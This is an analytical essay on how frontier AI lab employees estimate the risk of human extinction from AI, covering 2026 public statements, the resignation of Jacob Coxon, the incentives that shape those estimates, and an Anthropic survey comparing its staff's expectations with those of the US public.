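That month, employees of several frontier labs signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. Field counted 1,224 signatures in August, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 in September.

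In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies researching pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. According to TechSpot, he wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030, and that senior employees were more concerned than others. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he also thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

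Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high". He was speaking in a video for Palisade Research, a safety non-profit that collected testimony from worried lab employees, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

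Senior leaders also asked for slower AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed.

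Fortune compared Hubinger's figure with the 10% median estimate AI researchers gave in 2022 for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI. But the researchers' question had no deadline and included severe disempowerment, while Hubinger's estimate covers only everyone dying within a decade. If the risk were the same each year, a 10% chance over ten years would be slightly more than 1% a year, which is higher than superforecasters in 2022 gave for the whole period to 2100.

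### Safety staff and people who train models

Many of these warnings came from people whose job is to study the danger, so they may not contradict the claim that hands-on work makes people more optimistic. The table groups these people by the work they do.

| Person | Work | Probability in news reports |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% that AI kills everyone within ten years |
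| Neel Nanda | Safety researcher at Google DeepMind | At least 10% for human extinction |
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe | Alignment research engineer at OpenAI | None |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist at OpenAI | None |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% that things go "really, really badly" (2025) |

Both extinction estimates came from safety researchers, Hubinger and Nanda. They work at companies that build the technology, but they also know more than most people about its hazards. Their figures could therefore support the claim that studying hazards makes people more pessimistic as easily as they count against the claim that hands-on work makes people less pessimistic.

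Coxon and Pachocki are better counterexamples, because Coxon trained models and Pachocki directs research at a company that does. Their statements show that people with a lot of hands-on experience can be alarmed, but not how alarmed they are. Pachocki could have made his statement whether he put the risk at 2% or 50%. Amodei gives a probability of 25%, but for a broader and vaguer outcome than extinction.

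The Peak's *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder* quotes Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, as saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, though "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed how high the stakes were, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt they had to win the race because they trusted no one else to act responsibly.

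The July statement has far more signatories, but they are not a representative sample. Anthropic alone had at least 1,334 employees in August, so the signatories were probably a minority of staff at the companies involved. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the statement. The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI down, which someone could want even if they thought the risk was small.

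Selection may also raise or lower the average risk estimate among lab staff. Safety researchers who join a lab are probably more worried than the average engineer, but people who think disaster is almost certain may refuse to work there. Among those who train models, departures like Coxon's can make the remaining staff more optimistic on average even if nobody changes their mind. If nine people on a team put the risk at 2% and one puts it at 30%, their average is 4.8%, and it falls to 2% when the worried person leaves.

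### Incentives to reassure and to alarm

The most obvious incentives at a frontier lab push employees towards low estimates of risk. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. At that valuation, an employee who owned one hundred-thousandth of the company would have shares worth $20 million. If that employee came to believe that the company should stop, they could lose that money, as well as friendships and the sense of doing worthwhile work.

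Status may have a similar effect. In Palisade's videos, employees said labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. One critic on LessWrong argued that these pressures affect the whole field of AI safety because, by the critic's estimate, more than half of its talent works at frontier labs. If so, even safety researchers at the labs might give lower risk estimates than they would if they worked elsewhere.

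But warnings can also benefit the people and companies that make them. A warning that a product might end civilisation suggests that it is extraordinarily powerful, and many people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing" ahead of the share sale. Warnings attract attention (Coxon's post received more than 110 million views) and make safety researchers' work seem more important. A company can gain from asking everyone to slow down if it is ahead or expects its rivals to refuse.

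The marketing explanation fits some of the evidence badly. Coxon told the public that his former employer was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger admitted that it had no plan for the central problem. Neither statement seems likely to attract investors. The lab researchers interviewed in 2025 also took the danger seriously, even though they were anonymous and could gain no publicity. However, anonymity would not remove sincere bias, such as wanting to believe that one's work is the most important in the world.

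Anthropic planned to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe, because companies selling shares routinely list dangers, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and may include risks they consider very unlikely.

Leaders' public positions also change with the political situation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) notes that Altman signed a statement on extinction risk and asked the US Senate for licensing in 2023, but by 2025 was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he supported Amodei's call to slow down. These two shifts may reflect changes in his estimate of the risk, or only in what he thought it useful to say.

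Actions that cost money are harder to dismiss than statements. Fortune reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause some training, and OpenAI said it had held back a model more powerful than the one it had just released. But both companies also launched new models that month. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the companies were exaggerating how much they needed one another's cooperation and could simply slow down.

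### What Anthropic's staff expect

A survey of employees would avoid relying on those who choose to speak out. Anthropic has published one that compares its staff with the American public, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), but it covers what AI will be able to do and how it will affect work. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August 2026.

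| Expectation or experience | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030 | More than 50% | 5% of workers |
| AI cuts the time a suitable task takes by at least three-quarters | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and how much time it saves. According to the Korean summary, when the researchers put each group's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% among staff and 5.4% among the public. Different beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap. The researchers thought the groups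 differed because their members had different experience of AI's abilities.

Anthropic employees and the public may have answered the questions about jobs differently partly because they do different work. Many employees write software, which AI does well, while the public includes nurses, drivers and builders. Different work can't explain the gap over a Nobel-level discovery, because everyone was judging the same achievement. Staff may know more about coming models, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join Anthropic. Employees' financial stake might also raise their expectations. In the staff's favour, Todd found that company leaders have recently predicted AI progress better than the public has.

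High expectations of AI's abilities can raise a person's estimate of the risk even if they think AI is fairly easy to control. Suppose an employee is 90% sure that AI will soon be able to replace human scientists, and an outsider is only 40% sure. If both see a 5% chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, and none without it, the employee's overall estimate is 4.5% and the outsider's is 2%. The employee would have to lower the 5% figure to about 2.2% to match the outsider's overall estimate. Working on AI could therefore make people more confident about controlling it and still leave them more worried overall.

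No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of frontier-lab employees how likely they think human extinction is. Such a survey would not be difficult to run. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire about how staff use AI, already asks people which team they are on, whether they do research or engineering, and when they joined. A survey that collected the same details and asked about extinction could compare safety researchers with the people who train models. Asking new employees when they start and every year afterward, even if they leave, would begin to show whether the work itself changes their minds.
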